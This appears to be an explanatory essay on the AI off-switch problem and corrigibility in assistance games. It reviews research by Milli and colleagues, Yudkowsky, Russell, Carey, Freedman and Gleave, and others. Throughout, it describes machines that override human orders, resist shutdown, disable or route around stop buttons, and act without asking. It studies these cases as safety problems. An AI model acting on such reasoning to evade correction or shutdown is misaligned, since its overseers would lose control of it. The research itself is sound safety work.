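The best robot counts the latest order as evidence and then acts on the mean of its belief about θ. Milli and colleagues prove that this robot always obeys if and only if the human is rational. A rational human orders the best action under the true θ, so the robot can discard every θ under which some other action would be better. The order is then best under all the remaining values, and therefore under their mean. If the human sometimes errs, a robot whose prior includes the true θ eventually learns it well enough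 to recognise mistaken orders, and it does better by not carrying them out.

In a small example, the woman with the vacuum robot always prefers the same one of two tools, which is worth 1 to her, while the other is worth 0. The robot starts with even odds on which one she prefers. Each day she orders her preferred tool with probability 0.8, and the robot obeys whenever it has no reason to prefer either tool.

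| Day | Robot obeys | Robot uses the right tool | Autonomy advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 80% | 0 |
| 2 | 100% | 80% | 0 |
| 3 | 84% | 90% | 0.10 |
| After many days | 80% | 100% | 0.20 |

If she orders the brush on the first two days and the motor on the third, the odds are still four to one that she prefers the brush, so the robot ignores the third order. After many days it obeys only when she is right. It still obeys 80% of her orders, but it no longer defers to her, because it does what it would have done without them. Milli and colleagues prove the general result for robots that act on an estimate of θ, as long as the estimate converges on the true value.

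If she orders the right tool only 60% of the time, the robot's advantage is smaller on the third day, at about 0.05, but it eventually reaches 0.4. A human who makes more mistakes gives the robot more to correct but poorer evidence to learn from. Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 10 actions and 10 features. They drew the features' values and weights at random from normal distributions and made the human noisily rational, with β = 2. Over time, the robot's advantage rose to the maximum and its obedience fell to the share of orders that were best. With more error-prone humans, the advantage rose more slowly but ended up higher.

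### When the robot's list of features is wrong

The robot in these simulations used a shortcut called maximum likelihood. It picks the single θ that makes the orders so far most probable, ignoring its prior, rather than averaging over its whole belief. Milli and colleagues prove that this robot obeys the first order from a noisily rational human whenever any robot that acts on an estimate of θ would. It refuses that order only if no value of θ could make it the best choice. For example, suppose a vacuum cleaner has three speeds, with equal steps in noise and suction between them. The middle speed is never the best choice, because the top speed is better if the extra suction is worth the noise, and the lowest is better if it isn't. A robot whose model includes only noise and suction will therefore treat an order for the middle speed as a mistake.

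Unlike the maximum-likelihood robot, a robot that averages over its belief is not guaranteed to follow the first order, because a strong prior can outweigh it. It is also more sensitive to errors in β, the human's assumed reliability. If the maximum-likelihood robot assumes a β twice as large as the true one, only the scale of its estimate of θ changes, so it ranks actions the same way. For the averaging robot, β sets how much weight the human's orders get relative to the prior, so a wrong value can change its actions. Milli and colleagues therefore prefer the maximum-likelihood robot, even though the averaging robot is the best one when all its assumptions are correct.

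Milli and colleagues then gave the robot the wrong list of features. When features were missing, the robot obeyed less than it would have with the correct list, and its autonomy advantage could become negative, meaning a robot that always complied would have served the human better. When the list contained irrelevant extras, the robot obeyed more and still eventually reached the maximum advantage. For example, a woman might order her robot vacuum to run at its middle speed because the top speed frightens her cat and the lowest leaves hair on the rug. A robot without a feature for the cat would attribute the order to carelessness, while one with too many features would have more ways to explain it. Milli and colleagues recommend including too many features rather than too few.

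They also propose a way for the robot to detect that its model is missing features. The robot obeys for a trial period, and for each order it works out whether it would have complied if that order had been the first. A robot with the right features would nearly always have complied. If the robot finds that it would have complied noticeably less often, it concludes that its model is wrong and goes on obeying. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than the one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

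The check catches only orders that no θ in the robot's model can explain. When ten actions have random feature values, nine features are enough for every action to be best under some θ, so a robot missing one of the ten features would still pass the check. The simulated humans were also noisily rational, and Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real people are not. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are good enough.

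### Fully updated deference

A capable machine might foresee the end of that obedient period and act on it early. This is the core of an objection by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, sets it out. The argument has four steps:

1. The machine's prior and its rule for interpreting evidence determine what it will aim for once it has seen a given body of evidence.
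2. The evidence runs out in practice, because at some point nothing the machine could still observe is worth the trouble. It then acts on the mean of whatever belief it has left, just like a machine with a fixed objective.
3. From then on, an order to stop tells it nothing that it has not already taken into account.
4. It therefore overrides people wherever its final objective favours something other than what they want.

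If the machine expects to learn what to aim for, it also has a reason to resist being switched off before it has learned anything. Being switched off now would prevent it from acting on that knowledge later.

In Arbital's example, an AI considers three objectives equally likely to be the right one and starts pursuing the first. It sees its programmers heading for the shutdown button and concludes that the first objective is wrong, which leaves the other two equally likely. Suppose pursuing the right objective is worth 10, pursuing the wrong one is worth 0, and a compromise between the remaining two is worth 4. The humans, who know which objective is right but are less capable than the AI, would achieve 6 by themselves.

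| What the AI can do | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Pick one of the two objectives | 5 |
| Pursue a compromise | 4 |
| Shut down and leave it to the humans | 6 |
| Stay on, find out which is right, then pursue it | 10, less the cost of finding out |

The AI shuts down if the last row is left out, even though it is better than the humans at pursuing either objective. When that row is included, the AI stays on unless finding out lowers the payoff by more than 4.

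Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that the original off-switch game leaves out the robot's option of disabling the switch and learning elsewhere. That option is worth no more than asking a rational human, as with Alice's diary, but it can be worth more than asking one who makes mistakes. If the robot's belief about an action's value has mean 10 and standard deviation 20, asking someone who is wrong 5% of the time is worth 13.06, while learning the exact value elsewhere is worth 13.96. The robot then gains by disabling the switch if doing so and learning elsewhere reduces its payoff by less than 0.9. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on what else the machine can find out and how.

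Designers might try to rule out the case in the last row by making the AI believe it can never discover which objective is right. According to Arbital, this fails because the AI shuts down only if it expects the humans to pursue the right objective. If the humans' actions depend on which objective is right, the AI can learn the answer by watching them. Otherwise, deferring to them has no advantage over a compromise.

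A more radical remedy would be an AI that believes its own way of learning is flawed and expects to end up further from the truth than people would, however much evidence it collects. But the AI would treat any sign of such a flaw as more evidence, update on it, and then trust the result. Arbital compares the belief the AI would need to Death in Damascus, a puzzle in decision theory in which an excellent predictor tells a traveller choosing between two cities that whichever he picks will be the wrong one. Some decision theories can represent this situation, but Arbital offers the idea only as a direction for research.

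*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* leaves open the possibility that designers could choose priors that favour deferring. Such a prior would help most at the beginning, because the evidence would gradually outweigh it as the machine learned.

### Russell's replies

The blogger Scott Alexander's essay on the dispute, *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (October 2022), includes an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky. (CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at Berkeley.) Alexander imagines an AI whose designers have only partly succeeded. The AI intends to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, and its best guess is blue. When its programmers try to shut it down, they argue that it can't be sure of the colour without them. It asks them their favourite colour, learns that it is red, kills everyone and makes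 red paperclips.

Russell objects that the example assumes its conclusion. The AI can end up like this only if its prior gave probability zero to everything people might want apart from paperclips in a few colours. If the prior ruled nothing out, as he proposes, the programmers' attempt to shut the AI down would be strong evidence that people don't want paperclips.

He adds that an AI which is still uncertain will act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. Yudkowsky answers that the AI will stop doing so, even while uncertain, once it expects that further evidence will not settle its remaining doubts. The first table in this section supports him. At σ = 5, knowing the exact value of the action would be worth only 0.04, so the machine goes ahead if finding out would reduce the expected value by more than that, even though it still calculates a 2.3% chance of doing harm. The machine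 may never become certain, but its uncertainty protects people only while asking has almost no downside and their answers are almost always right.

Another of Russell's replies extends the off-switch theorem to the option of staying on to learn. "Keep observing" is also an action, so the AI can announce it and let people switch the AI off. If there is any possibility that observing does harm, for example by using scarce resources or blocking railway tracks, the AI does better to let them decide. This works if the AI can conceive of the harm. In the example with two remaining objectives, staying on is better than shutting down under both as long as learning has little downside, so the AI can only interpret a refusal as a mistake. The reply therefore depends on the AI's prior, just as his first objection does.

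Another defence accepts that deference ends but denies that this is a problem. The woman with the vacuum robot is better off with the right tool every day than with a robot that obeys her mistakes. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* proves that a machine which knows everything the human knows never needs to defer to her. Alexander distinguishes a sovereign, an AI so good that nobody would want to stop it, from an AI that people can stop when it goes wrong. If its assumptions are right, a machine in an assistance game gradually becomes a sovereign. Yudkowsky agrees that a perfect rule for learning preferences would produce one, but he objects that people want an off switch in case the rule is wrong, and a machine with a wrong rule won't let them use it.

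People also keep making choices, which gives the machine more evidence, but if what they want stays the same, each new choice changes its estimate less. For the machine that started at σ = 20, the first observation moves its estimate halfway towards the observed value, while the sixteenth moves it only one seventeenth of the way. New kinds of decision do more to keep a machine uncertain. After ten years of booking hotels for Alice, Rob may still have little idea whether she would want a risky operation, and its incentive to ask her about that could be as large as its incentive to ask about hotels was on the first day. But Rob would have to recognise that the decision is unfamiliar, and a machine with features missing from its model may not.

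A request to stop may also matter for reasons other than the information it contains. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) distinguishes a machine's preferences before anyone asks it to shut down from its preferences afterwards, and argues that a machine that cares about respecting what people want is unlikely to be indifferent to defying their orders. When Rob was 90% sure of a hotel and 2% of Alice's answers were wrong, it still valued the booking at 2.8 after she said no. If not being overruled is worth 3 to Alice, Rob should comply. Unlike uncertainty about what she wants, this reason to defer doesn't fade as Rob gets to know her. But Rob would still overrule her if it thought enough was at stake, and it must have correctly learned how much she minds.

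Russell and Yudkowsky agree on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Both expect a machine with a fixed objective to resist being switched off, and both consider it progress to have machines learn preferences instead of people writing them down. Russell compares this to writing an algorithm for square roots instead of guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky accepts that a rule for learning preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, but he doesn't believe anyone knows such a rule, or that having one would make the machine easier to shut down.

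Alexander thinks the crux is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of people that nobody can correct. Russell doubts that a small error would matter. If the prior excludes people's true preferences but includes a version under which they get 99.9% of the possible benefit, they would probably still do far better than without the machine. This is reasonable, but Russell measures the error by how much people lose, and an error that is small to describe can still have large consequences. Alice the engineer left only lava out of her reward function, but that omission could destroy the robot. Yudkowsky expects that any rule people can currently write down would lead to an objective so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything they care about.

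## When the machine's model of people is wrong

Russell's defence works only if the machine's prior doesn't rule out anything people might want. Even with such a prior, the machine can draw false conclusions about what people want if its model of how their behaviour reflects their preferences is wrong. More evidence may then make it more confident without making it more accurate.

### What more evidence can repair

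Suppose the woman with the vacuum robot wants quiet, but the robot's set of possible rewards doesn't include quiet. No amount of evidence can lead it to the correct reward. It will settle on whichever reward in the set best fits her behaviour, like the robot that had no feature for the cat.

If quiet is in the set but has a prior probability of only one in a million, evidence does help. Each time she picks the brush over the motor, the odds in favour of quiet rise about eightfold (0.95/0.12). After seven such choices, the robot considers quiet more likely than not, though it may annoy her a good deal before then.

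A false assumption about how her choices depend on her preferences is harder to correct. Suppose she wants a spotless floor but picks up whichever tool is nearest, which is the brush seven times out of ten. The robot assumes she is noisily rational, with a reliability of λ = 1, so it multiplies the odds that she prefers quiet by 8 whenever she takes the brush and divides them by 18.6 whenever she takes the motor.

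| Choices seen | Brush | Motor | Robot's odds on quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 325 to 1 |
| 20 | 14 | 6 | more than 100,000 to 1 |

Bayes' rule compares the two hypotheses only with each other. Someone who wanted quiet would rarely take the motor six times in twenty, but a noisily rational person who wanted a spotless floor would even more rarely take the brush the other fourteen. If the woman now orders the robot to use the motor, and the robot gives that order the same weight as any of her other choices, she must repeat it five times in a row before the robot complies.

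### Carey's faulty machines

A coding error can also make a machine ignore people. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) works through several small games in which this happens. At each step, a human recommends an action and a machine decides whether to take it. The machine can choose a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows its value. There is a 10% chance that a sign error by the engineers makes the machine score the risky action as 2 + 52θ. The machine's model leaves out the possibility of such an error.

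| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Risky action, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, as the faulty machine scores it | 2 | 54 |

A sound machine follows the human's recommendation because it reveals θ. A faulty machine takes the risky action whatever she recommends, because it expects that action to yield either 2 or 54. θ is 1 in half of the games with a faulty machine, so she loses 50 in 5% of all games. These losses contribute −2.5 to the game's expected value, and she can never win more than 2, so she expects a loss whatever policy she follows. Her best policy gives 0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05.

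Carey then adds a stop button, which the human can press after the machine has chosen the risky action but before the action does any harm. The machine still decides whether to obey. The faulty machine values stopping at 0 and carrying on at 2 or 54, so it treats the human's order as one of the rare mistakes it expects from people and carries on. The human still loses 50 in 5% of games, and no policy gives her a positive expected reward.

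A hard-wired button, which stops the machine whatever it believes, does help. The human can always recommend the safe action and press the button if the machine starts on the risky one. She then gets 1 from a sound machine and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. (If she recommends the risky action whenever θ is 0, she gets 1.45.)

This protection disappears if the machine can reach the same outcome without passing the button. A faulty machine will take that other route to avoid the risk that the human presses the button by mistake. Carey tries two repairs, a large reward for stopping and a simple version of utility indifference. The second makes the reward for stopping equal to what the machine would expect from carrying on once it has reached the button.

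| Added to the hard-wired stop | What the faulty machine does | Can the human expect a gain? |
|---|---|---|
| A way round the button | Avoids the button | No |
| A way round and a large reward for stopping | Stops, but so does a sound machine | No, she gets 0 |
| A way round that loses the machine a little, and the indifference payment | Stops when told | Yes |
| A way round that gains it a little, and the indifference payment | Avoids the button | No |

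The last case is realistic because a machine might find another use for the button's parts. Engineers could try to make the machine exactly indifferent between the two routes, but its preferences would then no longer determine what it did. If it broke the tie by asking the human, it would have to ask her about nearly everything.

Carey chose these numbers for illustration. If the sign error had a probability below about 6%, the first game would be worth playing. But the faulty machine would still ignore the button, because its incentive doesn't depend on how rare such machines are. The theorems from the off-switch game and from Milli and colleagues don't apply to it, since they assume the machine updates correctly from a correct model.

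A stop button is meant to work when everything else has failed, so Carey argues that it shouldn't depend on the whole prior and reward function being right. He wants a small module that watches for shutdown commands, overrides the rest of the system, and can be rigorously verified by engineers. The machine must have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore this module, and should have a slight incentive to keep it, even if its reward function, prior or list of actions is wrong. Carey thinks designers could describe such a system within an assistance game, but his own attempts to create these incentives fail.

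### Small changes to the off-switch game

Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, leave the machine's model of people intact and change the game. The original off-switch game lasts one round, the human is rational, and the robot can ask without penalty. They relax each of these assumptions in turn. In their version, the human can only tell the robot to shut down, and the robot has to carry out the order itself.

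Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth 1. It proposes the bad action first, and the human tells it to shut down. It would obey in a one-round game, but here it has 99 rounds left and no information about the other action. If it assigns an equal chance to that action being worth 1 or −1, staying on has an expected value of nearly 50. It therefore stays on, does nothing for the rest of the round, and proposes the other action in the next.

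Freedman and Gleave repair this by letting the human say "wait" as well as "shut down". If she chooses "shut down" when she could have said "wait", a robot that trusts her judgement concludes that nothing it could do later would justify staying on. The repair therefore depends on the second assumption, that she is rational.

Human mistakes matter more in a long game because a shutdown ends it. Suppose a robot can make 100 proposals, each worth 1, but the human mistakenly orders a shutdown 10% of the time. A robot that always asks and obeys earns 9 on average before she switches it off for good, while one that ignores her earns 100. Freedman and Gleave also expect more mistakes when the robot asks for approval of a plan with many steps. They suggest it could ask about one small action at a time, since people can judge those accurately.

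A commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* doubts this. Someone who had to approve each bit that a machine sent over the internet would understand each action but have no idea what the machine was doing overall. Answering many small questions also takes a lot of the human's time, which violates the assumption that asking has no downside. A household robot would be practically useless if it checked before picking up each mug, so it will sometimes act without asking, as Rob does when Alice is busy.

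Freedman and Gleave take some comfort that these robots, when they fail, typically pause or look for more information instead of carrying out the plan the human rejected. This is true of their examples, in which the robot correctly takes a refusal to mean that the plan is bad. Carey's faulty machine goes ahead despite the same refusal. The commenter makes a similar distinction: a machine can cope fairly well with irrational people if its model of their irrationality is exactly right and its prior is wide enough. In another comment, Gleave describes a machine that is certain its user loves vanilla ice cream, so when the user asks for chocolate, it concludes that they are too embarrassed to admit to such a plain taste.

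### Why behaviour alone cannot settle preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a machine cannot learn both how people reason and what they want from the same behaviour without further assumptions. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's reasoning, including its biases. The machine sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R), and has to work out both R and p.

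Suppose the woman always picks the brush. Several explanations, each giving the two tools different values, fit her behaviour equally well.

| How she chooses | What she wants | Motor | Brush | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the best option | Quiet | −2 | 1 | Brush |
| Takes the worst option | The reverse | 2 | −1 | Brush |
| Takes the brush whatever its value | Nothing in particular | 0 | 0 | Brush |

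A robot that accepted the second explanation would run the motor to help her. Watching her in other situations would not reveal the mistake, because a person who minimizes −R always acts exactly like one who maximizes R. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function. If the machine assumes nothing about the planner, then whatever it does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour will make its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

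When theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. Reversing the sign of both adds only a few characters to the program, so this measure cannot separate the first explanation from the second. The third is close to the shortest possible, because a program that describes her behaviour needs almost no extra code to specify that she would act that way whatever she wanted.

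They also argue, without proving it, that the true explanation is probably much longer, because it has to describe every human bias in detail. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. The results about simplicity depend on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the true explanation is the shortest. But they would already need to know the true explanation to choose that language.

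People nevertheless infer what others want all the time. Armstrong and Mindermann's explanation is that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which preferences are likely and what counts as sensible behaviour, which they cannot have learned from observation alone. In one of their examples, a woman playing poker against Bob calls his bet with a hand that almost certainly beats his. She might want his money and be judging by the cards, or she might want to flatter him by letting him win and think, from his confident manner, that he has the one hand that beats hers. Most people would assume the first, and would probably need to know more about her and Bob before considering the second.

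The noisily rational model also contains such an assumption. Its formula depends only on λ multiplied by the reward, so changing the sign of both leaves every probability the same. Researchers avoid the problem by requiring λ to be positive, which means assuming that people tend to choose what is good for them. This assumption is reasonable, but observing the woman's behaviour could not have established it.

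*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a related result about records of a person's past. If two people would leave identical records but want different things, any method that uses only the records has at least a 50% chance of choosing wrongly for one of them, however long the records are. A reliable statement of what the person wants, or an intervention, can distinguish the two. But a statement is also behaviour, so a machine can learn from it only by assuming that people mostly mean what they say.

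### How large the errors can be

Normative assumptions rule out the more absurd explanations, but the remaining model will still contain errors. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate have studied how much harm these errors do. Their first paper on the question, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), treats two reward functions as either equivalent or not, so it cannot distinguish a small error from a large one. Their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measures the distance between the two functions, which is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. At about 0.5, the rankings are almost unrelated.

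Their most surprising theorem concerns the discount factor γ, which sets how much a person cares about later rewards. If the machine's value of γ differs even slightly from hers, it can fit her behaviour perfectly and still learn a reward function at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true one. This holds for all the standard models of behaviour, in any environment where actions affect what happens.

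Skalse and Abate explain the result with three states, which we can treat as places. A woman leaves work and can go straight home or stop at a shop on the way. Here are two reward functions she might have.

| | Rewards A | Rewards B |
|---|---|---|
| Work to home | 1 | 1 |
| Work to shop | 0 | −90 |
| Shop to home | 0 | 100 |

If γ is 0.9, the route through the shop is worth 0 under both, because −90 + 0.9 × 100 = 0. A machine that assumes this value cannot tell A from B by watching her. Suppose her rewards are A and her real γ is 0.95. She goes straight home, and the machine happens to infer B. This does no harm at first, since the machine also predicts that she will go straight home. But if an engineer later corrects γ to 0.95, the machine calculates that the route through the shop is worth −90 + 0.95 × 100 = 5, and it drives her to a shop she doesn't want to visit.

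The same thing can happen if her real γ is 0.901, but the two rewards on the way through the shop must then be more extreme than −900 and 1,000. A machine that considered such numbers implausible would avoid the mistake. Skalse and Abate accept that a narrower set of rewards could weaken their theorem, as long as it still contained the true one. They also describe their analysis as a worst case, in which a single pair of reward functions can count as a failure.

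They prove a similar theorem for a machine that is slightly wrong about what actions lead to, for example how often a tool jams. Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as damaging. If the woman takes the motor 50.1% of the time and the robot records 49.9%, it gets her preference backwards. This is a complete reversal by their measure, although she may hardly care which tool the robot uses. A wrong value for λ does not affect the ranking, as with Milli and colleagues' maximum-likelihood robot.

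These theorems show that a nearly correct model of behaviour doesn't guarantee accurate inferred rewards. They don't establish how often the errors are large in practice. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), which found that wrong models of behaviour could lead to large errors in the inferred rewards, but that better models reduced them.

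*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a more favourable result. It assumes that the person acts in every environment as though she had the same reward function, one close to her true one. The reward the machine learns then works about as well in new environments as her own behaviour does, apart from the usual error due to limited data. The assumption covers someone who is slightly mistaken about her goal, or who chooses more randomly than the machine assumes.

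The favourable result is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorems. They prove that a noisily rational model is robust to a person's real behaviour exactly when the model would predict that behaviour from a nearby reward function. The 2026 paper assumes this condition holds. It may not hold for a woman who always takes the nearest tool, because her choices change whenever someone rearranges the cupboard.

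### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to give the machine more models of people. Suppose the vacuum robot starts with a 1% belief that the woman picks tools at random. After her twenty choices, that belief has risen to 77%, and its belief that she wants quiet is just over 60%, instead of almost 100%. But if the robot also thinks her orders are random, it learns nothing when she tells it to use the motor. It needs a separate model of how she gives orders, and each added model requires more calculation. Carey points out that reasoning over every possible world and every possible set of values is intractable, so engineers will have to use approximations, which can also contain errors.

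Researchers can also make each model more realistic. Skalse and Abate list work on people who avoid risk or who give extra weight to immediate rewards. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies someone who is still learning the task, whereas most earlier methods assume that the way a person chooses stays the same. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates preferences and decision errors together. In tests on language models, this generally predicted new choices better than estimating either one alone. Good predictions do not prove that the estimated preferences are right, though, since Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed explanation predicts every choice just as well. Skalse and Abate doubt that any model of human behaviour can be free of error.

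A machine could instead look for signs that its model is wrong. If someone wanted quiet and chose the way the robot assumes, the chance of them taking the motor six or more times in twenty would be only about 1 in 4,000. The robot could notice such an unlikely result even while its odds that the person wanted quiet were above 100,000 to 1. Milli and colleagues' robot makes a check of this kind and keeps obeying its owner if its model fails. The owner then loses any benefit the robot could have provided by correcting her mistakes.

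Such a check can also miss an error. In one of Carey's examples, a human repeatedly chooses the better of two actions, but the machine's model treats both as the same action, so it predicts her choices perfectly and passes the check. The machine then takes over and always performs the worse action. If the better action was shutting down, the machine will never shut down again.

Another approach is to update more cautiously when the model fits badly. A commenter on Freedman and Gleave's post mentions "safe Bayes", which does this by giving each observation less weight. If the vacuum robot counted ten choices as one, its belief in quiet after the first ten would be 64% instead of 99.7%. But it would need ten times as much evidence to learn anything true, and it would still eventually become certain of the falsehood unless it kept lowering the weight.

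Normative assumptions are unavoidable, so somebody has to choose them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and others in which people changed their minds about what was rational. An assumption that suits one user may therefore misrepresent another, and it follows from their argument that nobody can tell which assumption is right by observing the users' behaviour.

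A hard-wired stop works even if the machine misunderstands people, so it is a valuable addition to an uncertain machine. But it would stop the machine whether or not anything was wrong, even if a toddler in a self-driving car pressed the button. It also does not determine what the machine should do instead, and it protects people only if they notice the problem in time and the machine cannot bypass the button.

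## When human and machine see different things

The off-switch game leaves out the possibility that people fail to notice a problem because the machine knows something they don't. Alice knows best what she likes in a hotel, but Rob may be the only one who has heard about the building site next door.

Suppose Alice is perfectly rational and Rob wants only what she wants. A room is worth 10 to her if the builders have finished and −10 if they haven't. Rob has phoned the hotel and knows whether they have finished, while Alice knows only that the chance is 0.4. If Rob always asks her whether to book, she refuses every time, because the booking is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2 to her on average, and they get 0. If Rob instead books without asking when it knows the builders have finished, and otherwise does nothing, they do better, getting 0.4 × 10 = 4 on average.

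There are two ways to get the same 4 with Alice still in charge. Rob could ask only when the builders have finished, as long as Alice understood this and always said yes, though her approval would then be a formality. Or Rob could tell her what the hotel said. The conflict between serving Alice and deferring to her therefore depends on how much the two can tell each other.

### The partially observable off-switch game

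*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, analyzes the general case. It keeps the rules of the off-switch game, including a single round, a rational human and no penalty for asking questions, but makes the payoff depend on a randomly drawn state of the world. The human and the machine each observe something about that state, and either may see only part of it.

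In the main example, a human wants to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the machine has a piece of code that works on only one of them. She knows which version she has, the machine knows which version its code works on, and all four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
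| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the machine always waits. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2, so she approves. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

They do better if the machine runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. When it asks, she knows the code is modern, so she can approve it on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, where it would crash her computer. The expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, higher than for any other pair of policies. The machine acts without her approval only where a mistake does little harm.

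If the machine could tell her which kind of code it had, she would get every decision right, for a payoff of 2, so the machine would lose nothing by always asking her. Garber and colleagues prove that the machine loses nothing by always asking whenever the human knows everything it knows, even if neither knows other things that matter. The original off-switch game meets this condition.

### Why more information can mean less deference

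A machine does not necessarily ask more often as the human becomes better informed, as a variant of the file game shows. In this variant, the code is of type A or type B, and there are three equally likely versions of the operating system.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

At first the human can see only whether her version begins with a 1 or a 2. She approves if it begins with a 2 and refuses if it begins with a 1, because the code is then worth −0.75 on average. The machine's best policy is to ask every time, which gives a payoff of 1.

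Now suppose she can see the full version number. If the machine still asked every time, she would start approving on version 1.1, where the code is worth 0.5 on average, and the payoff would rise to 7/6. But her answers about type A code would get worse, because she would block it on version 1.0, where it is worth 1, and let it run on version 1.1, where it loses 2. The machine can't tell her which type it has, so it runs type A without asking and consults her only about type B. This raises the payoff to 8/6.

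Limiting what the machine knows can backfire in the same way. In another of the paper's examples, an assistant can fix all the bugs in a user's code. It can see whether there are few, some or many bugs, but not whether the user is a novice or an expert, who might be better off without its help. The assistant asks first when there are few or some bugs and goes ahead when there are many. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it goes ahead in both cases, because the fixes are worth making on average even for an expert. The payoff falls from 11/6 to 10/6, and the assistant asks in only one of the three cases instead of two.

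A little communication doesn't necessarily help either. In an example adapted from the paper, the machine sees which of three kinds of code it has, and the human sees which of four versions she is running. All twelve combinations are equally likely.

| | Kind 1 | Kind 2 | Kind 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 5 | −10 | −0.6 |
| Version 2 | −10 | 5 | −0.6 |
| Version 3 | −10 | −10 | 1 |
| Version 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

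If the machine can tell her nothing, its best policy is always to ask. She approves only on version 4, and the payoff is 2.5. Suppose it can now send one of two messages. The most useful thing to tell her is whether the code is of kind 1 or kind 2, since confusing those can lose 10. That leaves no message for kind 3, which can do very little harm, so the machine runs it without asking. The payoff is 3.32, compared with 3.28 if it still asked every time. With a third message the machine can identify all three kinds and goes back to always asking, for a payoff of 3.42. (The paper has −1 where this table has −0.6. With −1, the two policies for two messages tie, so the example as printed doesn't quite prove the point. Any value between −1 and −0.5 does.)

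The payoff rose each time the players gained information or messages, and Garber and colleagues prove that it can never fall if the two use the best pair of policies available to them. With messages, this is because the players can always ignore a new message and carry on as before. There is no such guarantee for deference, because asking adds nothing to the payoff in itself. Extra information lets the pair choose better when to run the code, which sometimes requires the machine to ask more often and sometimes less.

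### When the human reads nothing into a question

These policies rely on the human working out why the machine is asking. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes what can go wrong if she doesn't. A warehouse robot is about to make a fast grab for an item on a top shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is giving way and the stack will topple into the aisle. The floor operator can't see this. The grab is worth 430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, and she puts the chance of a bad shelf at 30%.

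At those odds, the grab has an expected payoff of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she would let the robot go ahead even if it asked. Asking would also reduce the payoff by 100, so the robot doesn't ask, and the stack falls. She would have stepped in if she had thought the risk was above about 34%.

If she and the robot both understood that it asks only when the shelf is unsafe, the question alone would lead her to stop it. The robot sees only an even chance that she cares this much about accidents, but such an understanding would still raise the expected payoff by 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 compared with never asking. The machine has no reason to consult a human who ignores what it knows, because she would block a good action in Alice's case and allow a terrible one here.

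The accident also depends on the robot having so few options. It can go ahead or ask, but it can't call off the grab itself, whereas the machine in the file game could call off its own action. Tong takes this arrangement from *The Oversight Game* (2025), in which the machine asks because of the rewards it has learned, not because it is uncertain about what the human wants. Tong finds that the problem can correct itself when the game repeats. The operator becomes warier after seeing stacks fall, or she learns what a question means, although that lesson helps her only from the next round on.

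Garber and colleagues consider a human who judges each proposal without inferring anything from the machine's decision to ask. They think this behavior is fairly realistic. Finding the best pair of policies for the human and machine is NP-hard, and in experiments, players who can't coordinate beforehand tend to reason only one or two steps ahead.

For such a human, extra information can lower the payoff. In one example, three situations are equally likely. The machine can't see which one has occurred, but it sees a separate signal that is equally likely to be good or bad.

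| | Good signal | Bad signal |
|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Situation 2 | 2 | −3 |
| Situation 3 | −4 | −4 |

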